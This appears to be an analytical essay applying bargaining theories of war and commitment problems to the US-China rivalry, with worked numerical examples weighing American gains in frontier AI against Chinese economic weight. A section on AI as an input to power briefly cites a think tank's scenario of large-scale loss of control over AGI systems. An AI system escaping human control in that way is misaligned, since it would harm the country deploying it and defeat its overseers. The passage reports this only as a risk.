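# Who Is the Rising State? Bargaining When the United States Gains in AI and China Gains in Economic Weight

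## Bargaining while power is shifting

The bargaining model of war is a theory in international relations that treats war as a failure of negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as territory or influence over a region, and each can try to take it by force. The theory's main question is why they would ever fight, since war harms both and a negotiated division would avoid that harm. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces this approach back at least to Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 described most conflicts as bargaining situations. Much later work builds on the version in Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Scholars now apply the model to rivalries in which one state is gaining on another, including the rivalry between the United States and China.

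### Why war is a puzzle

Leaders who go to war know beforehand that it will cost lives and money. Both sides would have done better to agree at the start on whatever division of the stakes the war ends in, and keep what the fighting destroyed. Fearon sets aside two familiar explanations for why they fight anyway: that leaders are irrational, and that leaders enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. He accepts that both matter in practice, but asks whether war could still happen between states whose leaders weigh all the costs and act sensibly.

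He illustrates the puzzle with two people who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each person (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range. It exists because fighting is costly, and its width equals the two sides' costs added together.

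The same reasoning applies to states. Let the stakes be worth 1 in total, let p be a state's chance of winning a war, and let c be the cost of war to each side. War is worth p − c to that state, and its opponent would concede up to p + c rather than fight. A state with a better chance of winning can therefore expect a larger share without fighting. The cost c is relative to the stakes, so a state that cares little about the stakes has a high c even if it expects little damage.

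Fearon's result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. It also assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with the survival of their state, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. Finally, it assumes that the stakes are divisible. This looks like the weakest assumption, since two princes cannot share a throne, but Fearon replies that states can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

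Even if a bargaining range nearly always exists, two obstacles can keep states from reaching a deal within it. The first is private information. Each government knows more about its own strength and resolve than its opponent does, and each has reason to exaggerate. If both people in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even between states that agree completely about who would win.

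### The commitment problem

No world government enforces agreements between states, so a state cannot bind itself today not to use the greater power it will have tomorrow. This matters a great deal when power is shifting from one side to the other, but does little harm while power is constant, because tomorrow's bargain will look much like today's.

When power is shifting between two states, the rising state is the one that can expect a larger share in a bargain later than now, because its prospects in a fight will improve. The other, the declining state, can still fight on good terms today, so the rising state would like to dissuade it from attacking. The rising state can promise to keep accepting a modest share after it has grown, but both sides know that it will then be able to demand more. The declining state may therefore prefer a preventive attack, meaning force that it uses now because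 it expects to be weaker later.

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. An older version of this argument held that it fears a future attack. Fearon disagrees because war will still be costly then, so the stronger rival will still have good reason to bargain.

Fearon's main example is Russia before 1914. German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Even without attacking anyone, a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, which German and Austrian leaders feared would destabilize Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In his account, this preventive motive made Berlin more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war alone, because German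 leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

The declining state has a commitment problem too, which Fearon mentions in passing. It cannot credibly promise to fight later rather than give way to larger demands. If it could, its bargaining position would not worsen and it would have no reason to attack now.

### How large a shift brings war

Powell's general rule is that a state fights when it can secure more by fighting now than its rival can credibly promise. In a simple case, this rule can be written as a formula.

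Suppose the stakes are worth 1 in each period, say a year. The winner of a war keeps the stakes for good, and war costs each side c in every period from then on. Both states discount the future by a factor δ, so a benefit one period away is worth δ times the same benefit today. A benefit of 1 in every period, starting now, is then worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. The declining state's chance of winning is p today, falls to p′ in the next period, and stays there.

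If the declining state fights now, it expects p − c in every period:

(p − c) / (1 − δ)

If it waits, the best it can hope for today is the whole of the stakes, worth 1, because the rising state has nothing more to hand over. From the next period on the rising state can get 1 − p′ − c by fighting and will not settle for less. That leaves the declining state with at most p′ + c in each later period, so the most that waiting can bring is:

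1 + δ(p′ + c) / (1 − δ)

The declining state fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition:

p − δp′ > (1 − δ) + c(1 + δ)

The left side grows as the declining state's prospects worsen. The right side contains the two things that keep the peace, which are the one-off payment the rising state can make today and the costs both states save by not fighting. If power does not shift, p′ equals p and the left side is (1 − δ)p. This is always smaller than the right side, so constant power never leads to war in this model.

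If δ = 0.9, c = 0.05 and p = 0.60, the right side is 0.195, and the condition holds when p′ is below 0.45. The table compares three possible falls from p to p′.

| Declining state's chance after the shift | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 5.95 | Peace |
| 0.45 | 5.50 | 5.50 | Indifferent |
| 0.40 | 5.50 | 5.05 | War |

The rising state can compensate the declining state for a fall from 0.60 to 0.50, but no credible offer can cover a fall to 0.40.

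The exact threshold depends on who gets the savings from peace. The condition above assumes that the declining state gets the best terms the rising state could credibly offer. Fearon instead lets the rising state make all the demands after the shift, leaving the declining state only p′ − c. With the same numbers, war then occurs if the declining state's chance of winning after the shift is below 0.55. In both versions, even if the declining state receives everything today, it needs at least half of the stakes in each later period to make waiting worthwhile.

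Patience makes war more likely here because a patient state gives little weight to a single generous concession and a lot of weight to a permanent loss. As δ approaches 1, the condition for war becomes p − p′ > 2c, meaning that the fall in p is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. With c = 0.05, that is a fall of more than ten percentage points.

Higher costs, by contrast, make war less likely. With δ and p as before, once war costs each side more than about 0.26 of the stakes per period, the declining state would not fight even if its chance of winning were about to drop to zero. Two nuclear-armed states may well face costs that high, in which case a shift in power between them would change the terms of the peace but not lead to war.

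It is unclear how often real shifts are this large. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a later handbook chapter, concedes that the condition seems to require a very large shift and that this may look suspect. A declining state can offset part of the change by moving resources from civilian to military use. He adds that anything that lets the rising state offer more, such as borrowing or help from a third party, makes a peaceful settlement easier to reach. He also says that models like this are too general to be fitted seriously to real cases. The figure of 0.45 therefore illustrates the logic and is not an estimate for any actual rivalry. The fall in the example also comes all at once, and slower shifts are usually easier to manage.

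### Why the rising state prefers to wait

Many shifts in power do not meet the condition for war, and the two states keep bargaining. They can still disagree about how long an agreement should last. They could make a permanent settlement, a division that both promise to keep however their power changes, or they could renegotiate as it changes.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and the two sides always split the savings from peace evenly, so each one's share equals its chance of winning. If they renegotiate, the rising state gets 0.40 today and 0.45 in every later period, worth 4.45 in total. If it signs a permanent settlement based on today's balance of power, it gets 0.40 forever, worth 4.00. The declining state would receive 5.55 from renegotiation and 6.00 from the permanent settlement. Renegotiation still gives it slightly more than the 5.50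 it expects from war, so it does not attack, but it would much rather fix the terms now.

This is why a rising state prefers delay, which here means declining a permanent settlement now in the hope of better terms later. It refuses a permanent share that reflects only its present strength. A permanent share of 0.445 would be worth as much to it as renegotiation, because that share already allows for its future growth.

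The commitment problem complicates this picture, since a rising state could sign a permanent settlement and break it later. The settlement is a real sacrifice for the rising state, and of much value to the other side, only if something holds the rising state to it, for example if it has physically given up part of what makes it grow. Fearon points out that a rising state sometimes has an incentive to do this, because limiting its own growth may spare it an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to allow its rivals matching gains. A modern grand bargain would also need something to hold the rising state to its terms.

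A rising state can gain by refusing to bind itself to a permanent settlement, but if it also refuses to negotiate, it can bring on the war it wants to avoid. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.60 to 0.52 instead, with even splits as before. If it receives only its normal share of 0.60 today, the total value of waiting is 5.28, which is less than the 5.50 it expects from fighting, so it attacks. The rising state can prevent this by offering 0.82 today. It then keeps only 0.18 in the first period but 0.48 in each later one, for a total of 4.50, compared with 4.00 from a permanent settlement at today's power and 3.50 from war.

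So a rising state may have good reason to negotiate often, and even to make large concessions, while its rival is still strong. Short, renewable agreements are compatible with delay because each one settles only the present division. In the model in Powell's handbook chapter, the two sides can likewise commit to a division of today's benefits but not of future ones. The declining state has the opposite interest and should push for long agreements and limits on its rival's growth.

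### One number for power

All of this depends on measuring relative power with a single number, p. The two states' chances of winning add up to 1, so whatever one gains the other loses. If p is changing, one state is rising and the other is declining, and it is clear which should want to wait.

The United States is gaining in frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, while China is gaining in manufacturing, electricity and much else that makes up economic weight.

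## What the model says when two kinds of power move in opposite directions

Because relative power sums to one, the two countries cannot both be rising states overall. Both can build better models and larger factories every year, but only one can be improving its prospects in a fight against the other. Each government can still believe it is the rising state, because nobody knows how much a lead in AI is worth compared with a lead in ships or electricity.

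When each rival gains on one dimension of power and loses on another, their trajectories are crossed. To apply the model, one has to combine the dimensions into a net trajectory, a single path for overall relative power. A weighted average is the simplest way. If the US share of AI power is a, its share of economic power is e, and AI has a weight of w, the net US share is:

wa + (1 − w)e

If the US share of AI power rises by 0.06 in one period and its share of economic power falls by 0.04, the United States is rising overall if w, the weight on AI power, is above 0.4. That threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Bargaining theory does not supply a value for w, which depends on conversion (turning strength on one dimension into strength on another) and on what sort of war or crisis the two sides have in mind.

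The three cases below extend the arithmetic of Fearon and Powell to shifts that last several periods. Neither worked through these cases, and the shares are invented numbers, not estimates of either country's real position. As before, the two sides split the savings from peace evenly, so each side's share equals its chance of winning a war. Unless stated otherwise, the discount factor δ is 0.9 and war costs each side 0.05 of the stakes in every period.

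To compare a changing share with a permanent settlement, we can find the constant share that has the same value as the whole path. This is the sum of the shares in each period, each multiplied by (1 − δ)δᵗ, where t is the number of periods from now. At δ = 0.9, the present period has a weight of 0.10, the next has 0.09, and all periods from the sixth onwards have 0.59 together, so the long run counts for more than half of the total.

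### A shared forecast with a peak

Suppose both governments expect the US share to rise for two periods, as the American lead in AI grows, and then to fall as China's economic weight comes to matter more. Such a path would not be unusual. In *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, Doran treats a great power's relative power as following a long curve of rise and decline.

| Period | US share if terms follow power | Constant share worth the same from that period on |
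|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.50 | 0.497 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.477 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.466 |
| 5 and after | 0.46 | 0.460 |

The whole path is worth as much to the United States as a constant share of 0.497, although its share peaks at 0.60. An even split therefore almost satisfies both sides. Compared with waiting, it gives the United States 0.003 more per period and China 0.003 less, and any small saving from settling would cover China's loss.

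Each side would still like to choose when the terms become permanent. The best plan for the United States is to renegotiate for two periods and then fix the terms at 0.60, which is worth 0.586 today. China does best by waiting until the US share has dropped to 0.46, or by never fixing the terms. Neither can get its preferred date if both see the same forecast. At the peak, China would know that the future is worth only 0.490 to the United States and would refuse to sign at 0.60.

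Which state is rising depends on how far ahead one looks. Impatient governments give the most weight to the peak. With δ at 0.8, the path is worth 0.519 to the United States, which makes it the rising state overall, but with δ at 0.95 it is worth 0.481, which makes it the declining one. If Washington has the lower δ and Beijing the higher, each wants 0.519. Their claims then add up to more than the stakes even though they agree on the forecast, so different time horizons alone can block a permanent settlement.

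A settlement at 0.50 also has to last through the peak in period 2, when the United States could expect 0.55 from fighting. The United States would then have a reason to break the agreement unless something held it to the terms or war cost each side at least 0.10. So even two governments with the same forecast and the same patience can face a commitment problem in the middle of the path.

### The same facts with different weights

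Suppose the two governments agree about where AI and economic power are heading but disagree about how much each matters. Washington gives AI three quarters of the weight and Beijing gives it one quarter.

| US share | Now | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and after | Constant equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI power | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.749 |
| Economic power | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.314 |
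| Net share, Washington's weights | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.640 |
| Net share, Beijing's weights | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.423 |
| Net share, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.532 |

Washington will not accept a permanent share below 0.64. Beijing thinks the future is worth only 0.42 to the United States and therefore wants 0.58 for itself. These claims add up to 1.22, 0.22 more than there is to divide. Both sides prefer delay unless a permanent settlement would save them more than 0.22 of the stakes in every period, for example by letting them spend less on weapons or lowering the risk of accidental war.

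With these numbers, the United States is the rising state overall if w, the weight on AI, is above about 0.43, and China is if w is lower. Two well-informed analysts could easily disagree about whether w is above or below that value.

Forecasts of a single dimension can also differ a lot. *The Global Transition*, an August 2026 model of demographics, AI and economic power, uses the United Nations population projections of 2017 and then those of 2024. The 2024 projections are much more pessimistic about Chinese fertility, and switching to them is enough to change which economies lead over the century. The Nightly's *US-China power struggle*, a 2026 opinion column, questions whether the American edge in frontier models is a definite hard-power advantage while China has such a large industrial lead.

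Mutual optimism about the future does not lead to war immediately. Each side expects 0.45 from fighting now and much more from waiting, so neither wants to attack. This optimism encourages patience, unlike optimism about winning a war today.

The danger comes later, when one side learns that its forecast was wrong. Suppose Beijing's forecast turns out to be correct and Washington accepts this in period 3. The US share is then 0.46 and falling toward 0.38. From that point, waiting is worth 0.39 per period to the United States and fighting is worth 0.41. China could still keep the peace by conceding an extra 0.18 of the stakes in period 3.

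If instead Washington's forecast is correct and Beijing accepts this in period 3, China is at 0.36 and will fall only to 0.32. Waiting is then worth 0.33 to China and fighting 0.31, so it does not attack. Whether the disappointed side attacks depends on how much of its decline is still ahead when it changes its mind.

Whether the two sides keep waiting also depends on what they expect to learn. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) studies a bargaining model in which both players overestimate their future bargaining power, measured as the chance of making the offers. Excessive optimism alone cannot cause a delay in this model. If the players learn slowly enough, they agree immediately. But if they learn as they go and are patient enough, they can put off agreement for a very long time, because each expects the evidence to persuade the other.

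In a later review, Yildiz (2011) adds that a nearby deadline has a similar effect, because optimistic players hold out until the last period before it.

His players cannot go to war and their power does not shift, so his results do not carry over directly to states. But they suggest that the United States and China have a reason to wait if both expect the next few years to reveal what AI is worth and both think the evidence will favour them. If each expected the other never to change its mind, neither would gain much by waiting to persuade the other. A permanent settlement may therefore be easier to reach when both sides expect to learn nothing soon, or after most of the evidence has come in.

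This makes the theory hard to test on past wars. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a test requires a measure of how leaders expected power to change, and the usual data record only the power that states had. When two kinds of power move in opposite directions, a test would also require knowing how much weight leaders gave each kind.

### When each side fears the other's strength

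The weights can also be reversed. Suppose Washington worries most about Chinese industry and gives economic power three quarters of the weight, while Beijing worries most about American AI and gives AI three quarters. Washington then expects the US share to fall to 0.38 and Beijing expects it to rise to 0.68, so each believes it is the declining state.

Both then want a permanent settlement soon, and one is easiest to sign in this situation. The United States would accept any share of the stakes above 0.42, and China any share above 0.36, which leaves 0.22 to divide between them. An even split gives each state more than its minimum, so both do better than they expect to if they wait.

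This is also the most dangerous situation if the two states fail to sign an agreement. Fighting now is worth 0.45 to each, while continuing to renegotiate is worth about 0.42 to the United States and 0.36 to China. To make up the difference, the United States would need about 0.77 of the stakes in the present period and China about 1.40, which is more than the whole. No division of the present period's stakes can satisfy both, so only an agreement about later periods would help, and the commitment problem stands in the way of that.

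Higher costs of war remove this danger. In this example, neither state would attack if war cost each of them more than about 0.14 of the stakes per period. The fear would still create pressure for a deal but would no longer be a reason to strike first.

Two optimistic governments will tend to postpone a settlement and stay at peace for a while. Two pessimistic governments have more to offer each other, but they also need firmer guarantees, such as verifiable limits on computing power or weapons.

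### Jumps and drifts

AI and economic power may also change at different speeds. A country's share of world manufacturing changes gradually, but some AI forecasts include a sudden leap that gives one country a decisive advantage in cyber operations or weapons research. This difference matters because of the one-shift condition.

Suppose an AI breakthrough cuts China's share from 0.50 to 0.30 in one period. Fighting beforehand is worth 4.50 to China, and the best credible offer from the United States is worth 4.15, so China does better by fighting. If China's share instead falls by only 0.02, to 0.48, the best offer is worth 5.77 and China has no reason to fight. At these values, China attacks preventively only if its share drops by more than about 0.16 in one period.

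The result depends on the cost of war. If war costs each side 0.07 of the stakes per period instead of 0.05, the United States can offer China enough to prevent war even with the drop to 0.30. The jump causes war only if China considers the costs of war fairly small compared with what is at stake, for example because its leaders think their survival is at risk.

Krainin (2015), however, in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that small steps can add up. He analysed a model in which the shift can take any number of periods and both sides have complete information, and found a sufficient condition for war that covers more situations than earlier models did. A slow shift can cause preventive war if it persists, and the war may come only after a delay.

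A simple extension of the one-shift condition shows how this can happen (it is not Krainin's own proof). A rising state always has the option of accepting nothing for k periods and then fighting. If pₖ is the declining state's chance of winning after k periods, this option is worth δᵏ(1 − pₖ − c) to the rising state, so it will never settle for less. The declining state, whose chance of winning today is p₀, can get p₀ − c by fighting now. If the two add up to more than the stakes, peace cannot last for all k periods:

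δᵏ(1 − pₖ − c) > 1 − p₀ + c

With k = 1 this is the same condition as before. If p₀ is 0.50 and c is 0.05, the right side is 0.55.

| Fall in China's share | δ | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.30 in one period | 0.90 | 0.585 | War |
| 0.50 to 0.48 in one period | 0.90 | 0.423 | Peace |
| 0.50 to 0.30 over ten periods | 0.90 | 0.227 | Peace |
| 0.50 to 0.48 in one period | 0.99 | 0.465 | Peace |
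| 0.50 to 0.30 over ten periods | 0.99 | 0.588 | War |

For very patient governments, the ten small steps are as dangerous as the single jump, although no step would be dangerous alone. The drift first meets the condition after eight periods, when China's share has fallen to 0.34. As δ approaches 1, the effect of the fall depends less and less on its speed. At δ = 0.9 the same drift is harmless because the worst of the decline is too far away. If a period is a year, a δ of 0.99 means a government gives a benefit ten years from now about 90 percent of the weight of one today. Some leaders may plan like this, but it is a strong assumption.

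The incentive to delay is clearest when the jump in power is still some way off. Suppose both sides expect China's share to stay at 0.50 for one more period and then drop to 0.30. China has no reason to fight now, because it can take its normal share this period and attack in the next, when its chance of winning will be the same. A government that expects its rival to make a breakthrough can therefore stay peaceful for years and become dangerous shortly before the breakthrough arrives, so early calm is weak evidence that the shift is safe.

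Suppose a breakthrough gives the United States 0.70 in the next period, after which China's industrial growth lowers the US share by 0.02 a period until it is 0.50 again. In this model, China has as much reason to attack first as it would if the US lead were permanent. Once the United States has 0.70, it can expect 0.65 from fighting and will not accept a bargain worth less, so the most China can hope for is the same in both cases. This result depends on the assumption that a war settles the issue for good. If the United States could not turn a short lead into a lasting victory, China would have less to fear from it.

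The objection to such long chains of reasoning is that states adjust as they go. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow argue that states press for better terms whenever they expect to gain from doing so. If everyone can see a shift coming, the terms should change with it, and grievances should not build up until they cause a major war.

Krainin's result does not depend on grievances, because the state that attacks is the declining one. In both arguments, though, costly wars are less likely. Kim and Morrow find that wars over shifting power become more likely as the expected costs of war decrease, and they say that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. They explain the big wars that followed power shifts as small wars that grew when other major powers joined in.

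### Keeping two kinds of power apart

Two states with the same net share can have very different kinds of strength, which the single number used so far may hide. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, distinguish military power, which decides who wins a war, from political power, which decides who gets what in peacetime through institutions, voting rights and control of the agenda. They argue that institutions change slowly in peacetime, so a state's peacetime share can fall behind its military strength.

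In the simplest version of the model, state A has a share m of military power and a share q of political power. In peace it receives q. In war it expects m minus a cost c, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. State A attacks if m − c is greater than q, which means c is less than m − q. The probability of war therefore equals m − q, the mismatch between the two kinds of power. Only the side with less political than military power wants to attack. War is therefore possible between states of equal military strength, and a large military imbalance does not lead to war if the peacetime division matches it.

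The model also has a two-period version in which the first war may be indecisive. The winner then gains some military and political power, which it can use later. This gives the militarily stronger side a further reason to fight if it has less than its share of political power. It may even attack when there is no mismatch between its military and political power, because a partial victory would bring it more political power.

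To test the idea, Herrera and colleagues used 325 pairs of neighbouring countries from 1960 to 2011. They measured military power by each country's share of the pair's troops and political power by its share of the pair's GDP. A larger mismatch went with more conflict under all three sets of control variables. The odds of a conflict starting were 8 to 12 times as high with the largest possible mismatch as with none, so a mismatch that is larger by 0.1 goes with odds about 23 to 28 percent higher. The conflict data also include threats and clashes short of war. Herrera and colleagues describe the results as correlations and leave causation to later work.

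At first sight the model fits the American and Chinese case very well. If frontier AI mainly improves a country's prospects in war, and economic weight mainly improves what it gets in peacetime, then the mismatch between the two grows as the United States gains in AI and China gains in economic weight. In the table with different weights, the US share is 0.83 for AI and 0.23 for economic power by period 5, so the mismatch has grown from 0 to 0.60. With equal weights, the net US share stays between 0.50 and 0.55. A model that measures power with one number would therefore predict almost no trouble, while the simplest two-part model would give a probability of war of 0.60, with the United States as the likely attacker.

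AI and economic weight do not correspond exactly to military and political power, however. Political power in this model means control of institutions, and GDP is only a stand-in for it. Economic weight also adds to military power, since factories build ships and drones, and AI may increase economic output. If industry mattered more in war and AI mattered more for setting standards and controlling supply chains, China would be the side with too little political power for its military strength. The mismatch would be just as large, but the likely attacker would be China instead of the United States.

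The model also assumes that power changes only through war. The American and Chinese changes are happening in peacetime, so the model can't show whether either side would gain by waiting. The sample contains only pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 24 nautical miles of each other by sea, so it excludes the United States and China. The chance of war is 0.60 only because the model allows the cost of war to be small. If a war between nuclear powers always cost each side more than 0.60 of the stakes, the same mismatch would never cause war.

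The two states could also bargain over each period's division, with the threat of force in the background. Herrera and colleagues work out this version too, with political power as the chance of making the first offer. For a known cost of war, the expected share of state A is then:

m + (2q − 1)c

The bargain falls within the familiar range, from m − c to m + c. Military power sets the middle of the range, and political power decides which side gets most of the savings from peace. War never occurs in the last period, but it remains possible in the first because the two sides cannot agree in advance on how they will use the power that a war would give them.

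The formula also gives a possible source for the weights on the two kinds of power. One more point of military power is worth one point of the stakes, and one more point of political power is worth 2c points. Suppose the US share of military power rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while its share of political power falls from 0.50 to 0.30. If c is 0.05, the US share in the bargain rises to 0.58. If c is 0.25, it stays at 0.50 because the two changes cancel.

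We can infer from the formula that peacetime power matters more when a war would be more destructive. This helps China only if economic weight gives a state more control over the agenda. If it does, an estimate of who is rising based mainly on weapons will exaggerate the gains from AI between two nuclear powers.

### AI as an input to power

One can also treat AI as something that changes how fast the other kinds of power grow. The usual starting point for this approach is the political scientist A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, which holds that a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state. In this theory, a country's power comes from its population, the productivity of its economy and its government's ability to mobilise resources.

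Kim and Morrow question how much catching up matters. In their model, equality has no special importance, and a shift that brings the rising state to 70 percent of the declining state's capabilities has the same effect on demands for change as a shift to 100 or 130 percent. They also argue that the calculation should include allies, since a declining power can form alliances to offset its losses. Krainin presents his result as a link between power transition theory, which is about shifts that last for decades, and bargaining models, which had mostly dealt with sudden shifts.

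*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies the theory to AI. It criticises earlier work for treating AI as a separate capability or as a matter for one sector. It argues that AI acts on the demographic, economic and political sources of power, and so can change how fast one state overtakes another. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not estimate any of the effects. *National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had earlier argued that in the long run AI will probably change how nations create power, as well as how much they have.

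If AI is a separate dimension of power, a US lead in it adds to US power immediately, in proportion to the weight one gives AI, but if AI is an input, the lead matters only after it has raised output, replaced missing workers or helped the government collect taxes and run services. Suppose China's economy grows two percentage points a year faster than the American one. To stop China from gaining, AI would have to add two points more to annual growth in the United States than in China. If firms in both countries use similar models equally well, the US lead at the frontier does not change the trend.

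AI could also work against the country that leads in it. Researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describe five ways in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change the balance between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AGI systems, and AGI's political effects.

A weighted average that gives AI a fixed positive weight cannot represent a country that loses power because its own AI systems fail. If such failures happen, the net shift in power would depend on how safely each country uses AI as well as on who builds the best models.

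## The case that China is the rising state

China is the rising state overall if AI matters little in the long run or if the American lead in it soon fades. The best-known advocates of this view are Kurt Campbell, deputy secretary of state under President Biden, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China and Taiwan at Biden's National Security Council. In *Underestimating China*, Campbell and Doshi (2025) challenged the belief, common in Washington after 2022, that China had stagnated and would never overtake the United States.

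### Scale and long rivalries

Their argument rests on scale, which Doshi defines as the ability to turn size into results. In an interview with ChinaTalk podcast host Schneider, he pointed out that many large countries never do this. The Asian "tigers" industrialised very quickly with small populations, and China then applied similar techniques to a population four times that of the United States.

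In *Balancing a Bigger China*, Doshi argues that among industrialised states with comparable productivity, the larger ones have tended to win in the end. He bases this mainly on Britain, which industrialised first and dominated the world from a small island. Its methods then spread to Germany, the United States and Russia. German and American firms had larger home markets, which let them spread their costs over more output and undersell British firms abroad. Britain's share of world manufacturing halved between 1870 and 1910, and by 1910 the United States was making four or five times as much steel as Britain. Doshi thinks America's position today is "closer to Britain's in 1900 than to its own in 1945".

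If the comparison holds, the American lead in AI resembles Britain's early lead in industrial methods. It is valuable while it lasts, but rivals can learn the methods, and a larger rival will eventually get more out of them. Doshi himself says little about frontier AI, but he recalls that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 helped turn American gloom about China into confidence within two years. He thinks both moods were poor guides to strategy.

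Dan Wang's 2025 book *Breakneck* argues that China builds so much more than the United States because China is an engineering state, whose leaders try to solve most problems by building, while the United States is a lawyerly society that is good at blocking projects. Wang also criticizes the engineering approach, which he blames for the one-child policy and the harshest Covid lockdowns.

The argument from scale is weakest in its assumption of "comparable productivity". International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections compiled by StatisticsTimes put output per person in 2025, adjusted for prices, at about $29,000 in China, roughly a third of the $89,000 in the United States. Doshi himself lists stalled productivity among China's problems. The assumption is easier to defend for particular industries, such as batteries and solar panels, where Chinese firms already lead. If AI raised American productivity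 much faster than China's, size alone would not decide the outcome.

### Factories, electricity and robots

Economic weight can be measured in several ways, and the results differ widely. The table shows the US share of the two countries' combined total on each measure. This share corresponds to e, the economic share in the formula for the net trajectory.

| Measure | United States | China | US share of the two |
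|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2026 forecast | $32.6 trillion | $21.6 trillion | 0.60 |
| GDP at purchasing-power parity, 2025 | $30.8 trillion | $41.2 trillion | 0.43 |
| Share of world manufacturing, about 2025 | 15% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | about 4,400 TWh | about 10,000 TWh | 0.31 |
| New generating capacity, 2024 | about 50 GW | about 430 GW | 0.10 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 38,500 | 354,000 | 0.10 |

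According to Doshi, the United States had roughly 30 percent of world manufacturing about 25 years ago and China had 6 percent. He also cites a United Nations projection that China will have about 40 percent in 2030 and the United States 11 percent. That would lower the US share of the two countries' combined manufacturing from 0.32 to 0.22.

China's advantage is largest in heavy industry and newer energy industries. It produces 13 times as much steel and 20 times as much cement as the United States, along with about three quarters of the world's batteries and 90 percent of its solar panels. Estimates of its shipbuilding advantage vary widely. Doshi told Schneider that China had about 200 times American shipbuilding capacity, while the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reporting a speech he gave in 2026, put the figure at roughly 500 times. The United States builds so few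 merchant ships that a small change in the estimate of its output changes the ratio greatly. For warships, Doshi puts China's advantage at only about three to one.

Electricity is the measure most directly linked to AI, because data centres need a lot of it. According to each government's figures, generation grew in 2024 by more than 6 percent in China and about 3 percent in the United States. China also added more generating capacity that year than the United States would add in eight years at its 2024 pace. This gap in capacity overstates the gap in future output, because most of the new capacity in both countries is solar and wind, which run well below their maximum for much of the day.

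Newer figures for robots come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that Chinese installations rose 20 percent in 2025, to 59 percent of the world total, while American installations rose 12 percent. The gap in robots already at work is narrower than the gap in new installations. In 2024 China had 43.5 percent of the world stock and the United States had 8.4 percent, or about five robots to one (IFR 2025). Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in China in 2025. IFR forecasts that the Chinese market will grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

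China's position looks much weaker on the latest count of robots per worker. In 2025 the IFR reported 567 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in China, which put it third in the world. IFR (2026) gives 166, which is behind the United States. The figures for South Korea, Germany and Japan did not change, so the federation seems to have revised its count of Chinese workers. China has about 2 million robots, so the older figure implies some 36 million manufacturing workers and the newer one about 122 million. If the newer figure is right, Chinese factories have far more work left to automate than the older one suggested. China would then be further behind in productivity today but have more room to grow.

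Industrial strength matters for bargaining only if it changes what a state can get. Doshi sees a direct military effect, since China now has the world's largest navy and largest stockpile of conventional cruise and ballistic missiles. He also points to 2025, when China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and Washington withdrew parts of its own trade and export-control policy. This is good evidence that industrial strength brings leverage in peacetime, but weaker evidence that it would do so in a long confrontation, because other countries can build refineries once they have a reason to.

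### Two measures of GDP

At market exchange rates, China has lost ground to the United States since 2021.

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's GDP as a percentage of US GDP | 41 | 62 | 71 | about 76 | 64 | 66 |

The 2026 forecast comes from the IMF's October projections, as reported in Minfin's *Світова економіка перевищить $128 трлн* (2026). China's factories produced more in these years, and its economy grew faster than the American one in real terms, so the fall must come from prices and currencies.

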